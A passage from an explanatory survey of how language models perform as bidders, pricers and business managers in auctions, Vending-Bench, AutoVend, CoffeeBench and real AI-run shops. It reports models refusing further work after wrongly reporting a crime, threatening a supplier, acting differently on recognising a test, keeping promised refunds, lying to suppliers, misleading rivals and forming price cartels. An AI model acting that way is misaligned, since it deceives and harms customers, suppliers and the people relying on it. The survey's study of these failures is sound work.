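- If you bid 25 and the highest rival bids 27, you lose an item you could have bought for 27, and miss a gain of 3.
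- If you bid 35 and the highest rival bids 33, you win, but pay 33 for something worth 30.
- If the highest rival bids below 25 or above 35, neither change makes any difference.

A different bid can therefore hurt you but never help you, whatever the others do. Testers like this auction because the best bid doesn't depend on the bidder's attitude to risk, so a cautious bidder and a bold one should both bid 30. The best answer to STEER's question about a guaranteed $10,000 does depend on it.

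*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes a 1987 experiment that compared sealed bids with an ascending auction, in which the price rises and bidders drop out one by one. The two are equivalent in theory, but people quickly learned to stay in the ascending auction until the price reached their value, while those submitting sealed bids kept making large mistakes.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran second-price auctions with three bidders, all copies of the same model. They measured the average gap between bid and value as a percentage of the average value:

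| Bidder | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% |
| People (estimated from published experiments) | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% |

GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, bid within 2% of its value in all but one of 87 bids. GPT-4o did so in only about 31% of its bids, and most of its other bids were too low. When people err, they usually bid too high. In one experiment from 1993, 67% of bids were above value.

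GPT-5-mini did worse in auctions where the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder sees only a rough estimate of its value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is probably too high, so bidders should bid less to allow for this. GPT-5-mini's bids were 14.8% off the benchmark under second-price rules and 30.2% off when the winner paid its own bid. Each figure comes from only 30 bids, but the errors are far larger than in the simpler auction.

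In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Llama 4 Scout made a truthful winning bid in all 30 runs, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. But Scout's winning bid was 90 every time, so its perfect record apparently comes from testing a single situation. Scout initially scored lower because the software read the first number in its reply as the bid, when the bid was actually the last number.

### How wording changes the bids

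Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, deliberately chose four older models that still make mistakes in second-price auctions, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. Each bidder's value was a whole number of dollars from 0 to 49. The researchers added different passages to the instructions while keeping the rules the same, and measured the average distance between bid and value:

| Added text | Without it | With it |
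|---|---|---|
| Lays out what happens if the bid wins and if it loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Says that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the model to be risk averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Explaining how the auction works helped, but asking the model to think harder about its opponents made it bid worse, because the best bid doesn't depend on them. The two improvements appeared in all four models. They were statistically significant as planned comparisons but narrowly missed the usual threshold after the researchers corrected for all twenty passages they tried.

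Switching to an ascending auction, where the model only had to decide at each price whether to stay in, also brought bids closer to the model's value. GPT-4o's average bid rose from $3.30 below its value to $0.50 below, and Gemma's from $5.30 below to $0.30 below.

The models usually explained their low bids by saying that they wanted to keep a profit margin. But the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding low does not widen that margin as it would if the winner paid its own bid. The models' explanations did not reliably show whether the extra text had improved their bids. Telling them that the bid decides only whether they win improved their bids, but none of their 600 subsequent plans mentioned this. Asking about the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43% without detectably improving the bids.

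Small bidding errors, such as the average of $3.20, cost little, as with the wallet maker's investment. Suppose a bidder values the item at $30 and faces two rivals who bid their true values, each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $49. Bidding $30 earns about $3.75 on average. Bidding $3.20 too low reduces this by about $0.12, or 3%, because the lower bid changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $26.80 and $30. Bidding $15 too low cuts the profit in half. Zhu and colleagues found some errors of $10 to $20, and these rare bids probably account for most of the money lost.

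### Finding where the money is lost

In many advertising auctions the winner pays its own bid, so bidding your full value earns nothing. The bidder has to balance the chance of winning against the profit from winning:

expected profit = chance of winning × (value − bid)

If an item is worth 100, a bid of 60 that wins 60% of the time earns 24 on average, while a bid of 80 that wins 90% of the time earns 18.

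Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, gave six small reasoning models a menu of five or seven bids, with the chance of winning at each estimated from the closing prices of real eBay auctions. The models don't need to explore, and a calculator can find the best bid, so any loss must come from failing to compute the best bid or failing to use the answer.

The researchers first made each model answer after 768 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They measured the gap between each model's bids and the calculator's, then read the reasoning to find out where it arose:

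| Model | Never evaluated the best bid | Arithmetic error | Ran out of room | Passed over the best bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 2% | 5% | 44% | 48% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5% | 2% | 11% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20% | 3% | 59% | 18% |
| Granite-8B | 11% | 22% | 6% | 61% |

"Ran out of room" means the model had already calculated the best bid's profit but hadn't finished the list when it chose another bid. "Passed over" means it finished the list, with the best bid showing the highest profit, and still chose another. Arithmetic was a minor problem for every model except Granite-8B. The wrong answers leaned towards the highest bid on the menu, which is the most likely to win but leaves the least profit if it does.

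Much of the loss came from the agent harness. Five of the models closed 91% to 100% of the gap between answering without reasoning and matching the calculator when they could stop on their own within 4,096 tokens. Phi-4-mini's score at 768 tokens rose from 42% to 84% when the harness marked the end of the model's reasoning before asking for the answer. A company that saw only the lower score might replace the model instead of changing a line of code in the harness.

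Test harnesses can also fail with stronger models. In the ascending auctions run by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy but never went through the price steps one at a time, so the software recorded no bids. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate sealed bidder in the study, but scoring those runs as failures would have made it look like the worst.

Khaleti and colleagues also wrote a program that flags bids that are inconsistent with the numbers in the model's reasoning. Replacing the flagged bids with the calculator's raised the six models' results at 768 tokens from 42–85% to 84–100%. A company could use the calculator for every bid if choosing from the menu were the whole problem, but real advertisers also have to spread a budget over time and protect a brand. Khaleti and colleagues expect models to lose more on these more complex decisions but did not test this.

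## Running a business in simulation and in a real shop

Running a business combines the pricing, ordering and bargaining that other tests cover separately. A shopkeeper who orders too little in March has less to sell in April and less money to buy stock in May.

### A vending machine and $500

Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents can run businesses. Their *Vending-Bench* (2025) gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots. The model must pay a fee of $2 a day for the machine. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

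The model acts only through tools, which let it search the web for suppliers, send and read emails, check its stock and bank balance, and keep notes. A second AI agent does the physical jobs, such as filling the machine, changing prices and collecting the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and goods arrive a few days after the model orders them.

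A formula determines how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, the usual sales at that price, and an elasticity, which controls how sharply sales fall as the price rises. Suppose a drink sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of 1.5. Raising the price by 20% to $2.40 then cuts sales by 30%, to 7 cans. If each can costs the model $1, its daily profit falls from $10.00 to $9.80. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products, adds some randomness, and shows the model only what it sold.

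The main score is net worth:

net worth = cash in the bank + cash in the machine + unsold stock at its purchase price

Suppose a model spends $200 of its $500 on 100 cans. Its net worth is still $500, because it has exchanged money for goods of the same value. If it then sells 60 cans at $3 each, it has $480 in cash and $80 of stock, so its net worth is $560 before fees. The last 40 cans count as $80 even if nobody ever buys them, so the score is too high for a model that orders too much.

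Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person who knew nothing about the task in advance did the same job for five hours through a chat window. These are some of the results:

| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| The person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
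| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The person reached only day 67, so their $344 gain was about $5 a day. o3-mini gained more on average, $407, but over at least 86 days, so it earned slightly less per day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than the person both in total and per day. One beginner's five-hour run is weak evidence of how well people can do.

The runs also differed more than the averages show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. In its best run, it kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage, and much of its final net worth was unsold stock. The only run that ended with more than $500 in cash was a different one.

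Many collapses began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the model tried to fill the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. A person would probably have checked again later, but in its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime and then refused to do any more work. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave him one second to pay it back. In o3-mini's worst run, the model typed the names of its tools as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so no tool ran.

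The failures don't seem to come from limited memory, although each model could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling on average 51 days after its memory had filled up, and across nine models there was almost no link between when memory filled up and when sales stopped (a correlation of 0.167). GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history. Removing the daily fee didn't help it either, and it often just waited for the next day.

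### The second version and its leaderboard

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* replaced the original test. The model runs the machine for a full year and is scored on its final bank balance. Leftover stock adds nothing to the score, so a good manager sells it off in the last weeks. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or change the deal after agreeing to it. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. Models also get better tools for notes and reminders. Petersson (2026), in *AI Engineer World's Fair 2026*, put a run at about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other agent tests on his slide.

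Andon Labs' leaderboard had GPT-6 Astra in first place in September 2026. Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three new models with six runs each. The table combines the two sources:

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
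| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |

Andon Labs reports a margin of $1,074 around GPT-6 Astra's average, about as large as Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol, so that lead could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5's lead over the newer Opus 5.5 could be too, since the margin for Opus 5 is $2,094. The gap between the two GPT-6 models and the rest is less likely to be due to chance.

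According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining or looking for better suppliers. Weaker models could be too trusting. Futurism reported in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before it had the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The model also bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6.

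Claude Fable 5.2 had the opposite problem and ranked only 12th in November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised that it was being tested and recalled from the published paper that each product had a reference price, an elasticity and usual sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was a test question. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Knowing the form of the demand formula should have helped, but any gain did not make up for its poor buying.

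The scores are well below what a skilled person might earn. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, and GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. The $844 in the original test, by contrast, came from a beginner who actually ran the machine. The models of early 2025 could beat that beginner, and much better models now fall short of the estimate for a skilled person, so a comparison with "human performance" depends heavily on which human the tester chooses.

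### Twenty machines and a simple ordering rule

Another way to judge a final balance is to ask what a simple program would have earned in the same business. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, made this comparison with a larger company. One model manages 20 vending machines for 180 days, spread over factories, campuses, homes, offices and commercial sites such as hotels. It starts with 40,000 yuan, empty shelves and no sales history, and can choose from 1,372 products. The main rules are:

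- Orders take about three days to reach a warehouse that all the machines share.
- Each visit to fill a machine costs 35 yuan, however many products the staff put in.
- Products expire 30 or 90 days after they reach the warehouse, and selling an expired one brings a fine of 1,000 yuan.
- The business pays 0.03 yuan a day for each unit in the warehouse and 80 yuan a day in fixed fees.
- A fuller machine attracts more customers.

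Shi and colleagues built the simulated customers from six months of sales records for 99 real machines. When they tested the demand model on eight later weeks, it predicted total sales to within 0.7%, although its errors for a single machine in a single week were about 47% of sales. They chose the customers' response to prices themselves instead of taking it from the records, and they also chose the profit margins.

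The rule-based baseline is a program that uses only information available to the models. It uses the critical ratio from the newsvendor problem to set a target stock level. Suppose a drink costs 4 yuan and sells for 6, so a missed sale loses 2 yuan of profit, and an unsold can costs about 0.5 yuan in rent and risk of expiry. The critical ratio is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, so the program should hold enough cans to cover demand 80% of the time.

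If the program orders once a week and delivery takes three days, next week's order will arrive ten days from now. The cans in stock, on the way and ordered today have to last until then. Suppose sales average 10 cans a day with a standard deviation of 5. Over ten days they average 100 with a standard deviation of 5 × √10 ≈ 16, and if they follow a bell curve, they have an 80% chance of staying below about 113. With 60 cans in stock and 20 on the way, the program orders 113 − 80 = 33.

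These numbers are invented, but the program makes this kind of calculation from the last 30 days of sales. It visits each machine weekly, chooses products based on what has sold, and tries small price changes to see whether gross profit (revenue minus the cost of the goods) rises.

Each of five models ran the business three times at its highest reasoning effort. The product score in the table compares the expected profit of the chosen products with that of a sensible reference selection, which scores 1. Pricing regret is the gross profit per machine per day that a model missed by not charging the best prices for the stock it had.

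| Manager | Final net assets (yuan) | Share of shelf space filled | Product score | Pricing regret (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 89% | 0.992 | 30.18 |
| Rule-based baseline | 210,970 | 65% | 1.034 | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 61% | 0.817 | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 82% | 0.622 | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 32% | 0.500 | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 42% | 0.661 | 3.29 |

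Every run made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the baseline, which it did in all three of its runs. The other twelve runs all fell too far short to blame on bad luck in a single run. Kimi K3's results varied the most, with a standard deviation of almost 42,000 yuan.

The models that lost to the program mostly made simple mistakes, which a program that repeats the same calculation every week doesn't make. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times, including products that had sold nothing in that period. It bought 80 more units of one of them when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since the previous day's visit, and added four units. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to put more units on the shelves than the warehouse held, corrected the mistake, and made it again five days later.

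The models also didn't clearly improve with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, their net assets grew more slowly late on than early on. Weather, holidays and accumulated stock had also changed by then, so this doesn't prove that the models failed to learn.

Shi and colleagues also calculated the growth in net assets per dollar spent on running the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first by a wide margin because a run cost only about $3, compared with roughly $240 for GPT-6.1 Sol. But a firm that wants the most profit should compare the extra cost with the extra revenue, as the raspberry farm does. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $237 more and brought in 175,000 yuan more, so it was by far the better choice.

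### Why the winner had the worst pricing score

GPT-6.1 Sol earned the most, but its pricing regret was about seven times the next largest, partly because regret grows with sales. Suppose a product costs 4 yuan, the best price is 6 yuan, and charging 8 yuan cuts sales to about 42% of what they would have been. For each can that would have sold at 6 yuan, profit falls from 2 yuan to about 1.69 yuan. The same pricing mistake costs about 31 yuan a day at a machine that could sell 100 cans at 6 yuan, and about 3 yuan at one that could sell 10.

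Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best pricing score, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of machine-days. Shi and colleagues hold each machine's stock fixed when they calculate regret, so an empty machine has zero regret and the score doesn't penalise a model for having too little to sell.

Busy machines can't explain the whole gap in regret, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept its shelves 82% full and had a regret of only 4.22. Its products were less attractive than GPT-6.1 Sol's, so it had less to lose, but a sevenfold difference suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol's prices were also further from the best ones. GPT-6.1 Sol's regret adds up to about 109,000 yuan over 20 machines and 180 days. The model could not necessarily have earned all of that, because different prices would have changed how fast the shelves emptied and how many visits they needed, and regret leaves out the cost of visits.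 Even so, its prices probably cost it a good deal of money, and it won because it chose good products and kept them in stock.

Moving the products GPT-6.1 Sol selected to better-suited sites would have improved its product choice by about 7%, compared with under 3% for the baseline.

### A coffee roaster among five other firms

In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a model has to bargain over supplier prices, which are fixed in AutoVend. The simulated supply chain has two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an AI agent and starting with $7,000. The tested model runs one roaster for 90 days, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms.

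The roaster buys green coffee from the farmers, roasts it and sells it to the retailers. Firms post goods for sale, make offers, send private messages and agree when to pay. Each agent can take at most 20 actions a day. Green beans keep for 60 days and roasted beans for 21. During a festival, consumers want four times as much coffee, and a spell of bad weather cuts the farmers' output.

The score is net income, which is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, running costs and losses, plus or minus interest. For example, a roaster that does nothing for 90 days pays $2,700 in fixed costs and writes off its starting stock of coffee, worth about $176. It earns about $70 in interest, so it loses $2,806 overall.

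Sugiura and colleagues also wrote a better rule-based roaster. It sets prices based on its own costs and recent market prices, buys what it can afford and process, sells off coffee that is close to expiring, and stocks up for the festival. The table gives averages over three runs. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the goods sold.

| Roaster | Net income | Revenue | Gross margin | Net income at low effort |
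|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $35,560 | 52% | $3,705 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $45,778 | 40% | $4,538 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $37,276 | 24% | $453 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | $28,272 | 29% | −$543 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $22,823 | 28% | $5,559 |
| Rule-based roaster | $3,163 | $20,735 | 34% | |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | $24,872 | 23% | $2,381 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $32,338 | 18% | $2,119 |
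| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $23,125 | 8% | $4,164 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were clearly ahead. The order below them is much less certain, because the rule-based roaster's income had a standard deviation of $3,475, larger than its average. Three runs are too few to show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than the rule-based roaster or whether GLM-5.3 is worse.

Margins explain most of the difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 52% of its revenue, about $18,500, or about $15,800 after fixed costs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took in nearly as much revenue from coffee but kept only 18% of it, or $5,800.

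Both leaders charged high prices, but only Claude Sonnet 5.5 also bought cheaply. Its offers averaged 15% below farmers' asking prices, compared with 2% to 9% below for the other models. Farmers rejected more of its offers but gradually lowered their prices, and it eventually paid about $4 a kilogram while the other models paid $5 to $7.

Much of that income came at the other firms' expense. The two farmers together earned $3,100 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the roaster and $10,500 when GPT-6 Astra did. All six firms together earned $44,000 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $54,300 with GPT-6 Astra. The roaster's owner would reasonably prefer Claude Sonnet 5.5, but its higher score doesn't mean it created more value. Each farmer had only two possible buyers, and hard bargaining would work less well in a market with many buyers.

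Sugiura and colleagues estimate that a roaster could make $33,400, and the best model earned only about half of that. Their estimate assumes that farmers sell at cost and that retailers take all the coffee, so no roaster is likely to reach it.

### First in one test, below the baseline in the other

Claude Sonnet 5.5 made five times as much as the rule-based roaster in CoffeeBench but finished with less than half the baseline's assets in AutoVend. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only other model in both tests, finished ahead of Sonnet in AutoVend and far behind it in CoffeeBench.

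Chance is unlikely to explain these results. In AutoVend, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell about 108,000 yuan short of the baseline, with a standard deviation of only about 11,000. All three runs used the same random seed, but the baseline's result hardly changed when Shi and colleagues tried other seeds. In CoffeeBench, Claude's lead over the rule-based roaster was more than three times the standard deviation of either.

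The effort setting can't directly explain the reversal either, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran at its highest setting in both tests. Effort does strongly affect this model's results. At low effort in CoffeeBench it still had a margin of 48% but sold less than half as much, and its income fell to $3,705. The rival roaster in the main runs was also Claude Sonnet 5.5, one setting below the maximum, and it earned $2,200. In AutoVend, the model's behaviour resembled its low-effort run in CoffeeBench, with good prices and little waste but too little to sell. Perhaps it did less work in AutoVend than its setting suggests. It made about six tool calls a day for 20 machines, while GPT-6.1 Sol made 22, although one call can cover many products.

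The agent harness might be responsible for that. CoffeeBench gives each model a terminal where it can write programs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 used scripts to combine several commands. GPT-6 Astra's script accepted offers above a minimum price, paid bills and listed unsold stock. At low effort the models stopped writing scripts. AutoVend's tools accept large batches of orders and let a model query its records, but none of them runs programs the model has written.

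Sugiura and colleagues repeated their test with a second harness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stayed in first place with $17,009, almost the same as before, but Claude Opus 5.5's income more than doubled, from $5,577 to $12,194. Nobody has repeated AutoVend with a second harness, so the harness's effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5's result there is unknown.

The difference between the tasks probably matters most. Andon Labs' best models combined good buying with steady work, and CoffeeBench depends more on buying while AutoVend depends more on steady work. In CoffeeBench a model deals with four products, two suppliers and two main customers, and it can raise its profit by bargaining. In AutoVend it can't bargain, and it has to keep 20 machines stocked from a catalogue of 1,372 products. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines empty while the warehouse held goods that could have filled them.

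But bargaining alone doesn't explain its success in CoffeeBench. If it had paid the farmers $7,400 more, so that they earned as much as they did with GPT-6 Astra, it would still have made about $8,500, much more than the rule-based roaster did.

AutoVend's baseline is also stronger than CoffeeBench's. Its program solves a well-understood stock problem in which buying prices are fixed and recent sales are a fair guide to future ones. CoffeeBench's program has to trade with agents that react to it, which makes simple rules less reliable. A model that falls below AutoVend's baseline may therefore be as capable as one that beats CoffeeBench's.

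Results can vary even within one test. When Sugiura and colleagues gave five of the models other jobs for 30 days, Claude Opus 5.5 was the best farmer and GPT-6 Astra the best retailer, so a model's success as a coffee trader is weak evidence that it could run a warehouse. When the five other firms ran on a weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash, the ranking of roasters stayed the same, but the leaders earned far more.

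### What a final balance mixes together

The pricing and bidding tasks in the last section can isolate a failure of calculation because the model has all the numbers. A business simulation also requires it to remember what it has ordered, keep working for months, use its tools correctly and judge whom to trust, and weakness in any one of these can ruin the result. o3-mini's worst run failed because of how it typed its commands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's because it misjudged a delivery, and Claude Fable 5.2's low rank came partly from suspicion. None of these failures shows that a model can't tell which of two prices earns more.

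A low balance is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons badly about economics. A high balance is stronger evidence that it can run that particular business, since all the abilities have to work together, but it doesn't show that each decision was sound, as GPT-6.1 Sol's prices illustrate.

Whether a choice is economically rational also depends on what the agent believes. A manager who thinks her goods have been stolen may be right to stop trading and call the police. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistake came earlier, when it failed to check whether the goods had arrived. Net worth alone doesn't show whether an agent chose badly or chose sensibly based on bad information, so a tester has to read the record of the run.

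A tester could check whether a model struggles with calculation by giving it the baseline program's recommended orders each week. If a model that had finished at 100,000 yuan then reached 211,000, its trouble was working out what to buy. If it still left machines empty, it was failing to carry out a plan. A company that has to deploy an imperfect model could likewise leave the ordering to the program and have the model choose products, deal with suppliers and notice unusual events.

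### Shops with real customers

Simulated customers follow a demand formula, but real customers can ask for anything and argue about the price. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small real shop. The shop lost money in its first phase, in 2025, according to a report by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. It did better in the second phase, but the companies had made several changes at once, so the improvement can't be credited to a better model alone or to any other single change.

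Anthropic's testers also set up a shop in the offices of the Wall Street Journal in December 2025. One AI agent ran a vending kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000, and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that these purchases ruined the business. A model that can price soda sensibly may still misjudge whether to buy a games console at all, and a simulation with a fixed list of ordinary products doesn't test this.

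Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies. The agents running them decided what to stock, how much to charge and which suppliers to use, and customers could send them requests over Slack, a workplace messaging service. People at Andon Labs helped with ordering and restocking for a fee. The machines had made more than $14,000 in sales, but that figure is revenue, so it doesn't show whether any machine made a profit after the cost of the goods and the help.

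Since then the company has moved on to larger businesses. Petersson's (2026) talk *Vending-Bench*, which shares its title with the original paper, describes real cafés, shops and radio stations managed by AI and explains how their records can become repeatable tests. Distill Intelligence, a site that collects company news, reports that an agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on a publicity event. Again, the sales figure leaves out costs, so it is of little use for judging profit.

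In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs' newest test, models think up their own online businesses and run them in the real world. By early December 2026, its page listed 15 of these businesses, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes. Together they had made 12 sales. Each business had lost money, between $18 and $503, for a total loss of $2,742.

New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures don't yet show that the ideas were bad. They are also a poor way to rank the models, because a model that never opened a business would currently rank first. An OpenAI model's Exhibit Volume had the smallest loss but no sales, while an Anthropic model's Santa Picked Up had lost $177 but found four customers.

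## Collusion, deception and inflated accounts in pursuit of profit

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on Vending-Bench 2 in February 2026, partly by not paying refunds it owed customers. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that it promised one customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and never paid. In its review of the year, the model listed avoiding refunds as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, according to the website Claude World. Andon Labs scores only the final bank balance, so every unpaid refund raised the model's score.

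### Two sellers who never speak

Sellers can also earn more by not competing, and language models can reach that outcome without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two models set prices for rival products over 300 rounds. Each model was given both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, and it could write notes for later rounds. It wasn't told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer.

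Each unit costs 1 to supply. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units, where the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Two yardsticks follow from this formula. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both sellers charge 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92.

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
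|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

Undercutting a rival who charges 1.92 earns a seller an extra 7.3 in that round. But if the rival retaliates and both end up at 1.47, each earns 11.4 less per round than at 1.92. It can therefore be economically rational for a seller that expects retaliation to keep its price high, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although customers then pay more.

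Every prompt told the model to maximise long-run profit, and none suggested colluding. The "profit prompt" repeated the goal and warned against anything that would undermine profitability, while the "undercutting prompt" mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. The researchers ran GPT-4 21 times with each prompt. Both led to prices above 1.47, but the profit prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits near the monopoly level.

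The difference wasn't that one prompt contained new information. Models with the profit prompt also said, when asked, that a lower price sells more.

Fish and colleagues have since added further experiments, including one in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. These are averages over the last 50 rounds:

| Sellers | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Single-round equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.29 |
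| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-4, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.25 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 |

GPT-5.2's average price was about 70% of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price, and its average profit was a little over 40% of the way from the equilibrium profit to the monopoly profit. Pricing above equilibrium persisted through two years of progress in models' reasoning.

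Telling the models to prefer earlier profit did not lower prices, although an impatient seller should worry less about future retaliation and so charge less. The models also mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often in their plans. Fish and colleagues speculate that discussing the future at all made the models consider it more.

### Fear of a price war

The models' written plans contained 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, most of them about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to an earlier round, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The model then charged 0.039 more on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The effects are small, but they are causal evidence that the written plans influenced prices.

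In practice, the models retaliated only weakly. With the profit prompt, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next round. Dropping from 1.92 to 1.66 would still be profitable against a response that small. The sellers may have been avoiding a price war that their rival would never have started, although a deep cut might have provoked a stronger reaction than the small price changes in the data did.

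In another experiment, a model with the profit prompt faced one with the undercutting prompt, and the undercutter charged less and earned more. This also suggests that high prices could come partly from a failure to find the best response, so a regulator can't assume that each seller has worked out a collusive strategy.

The behaviour also appears outside price setting. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that models choosing how much of several goods to produce divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues also tested auctions in which two bidders valued the item equally and the winner paid its own bid. In equilibrium, both bid the full value and earn nothing. Bidders reminded that lower bids cost less earned 11.5% of the item's value per auction on average, while those reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%.

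When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user into collusion, its answer was no. A merchant acting in good faith could ask the same question, believe the answer, and still end up charging customers too much.

### Price cartels and invented quotes in Vending-Bench

Models in Vending-Bench can lie and make explicit agreements. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Andon Labs told the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest product, so an agreement on prices is worth a lot.

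Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing arrangement. It told a rival that it and GPT-5.2 had settled on $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water, and invited the rival to join, according to the business magazine Inc. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. It falsely told one supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut.

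Later Claude models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, found price-fixing but none of the earlier deception. In one case, Opus 4.8 noticed that it was colluding, decided that the simulation allowed this, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two models equally likely to form cartels would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

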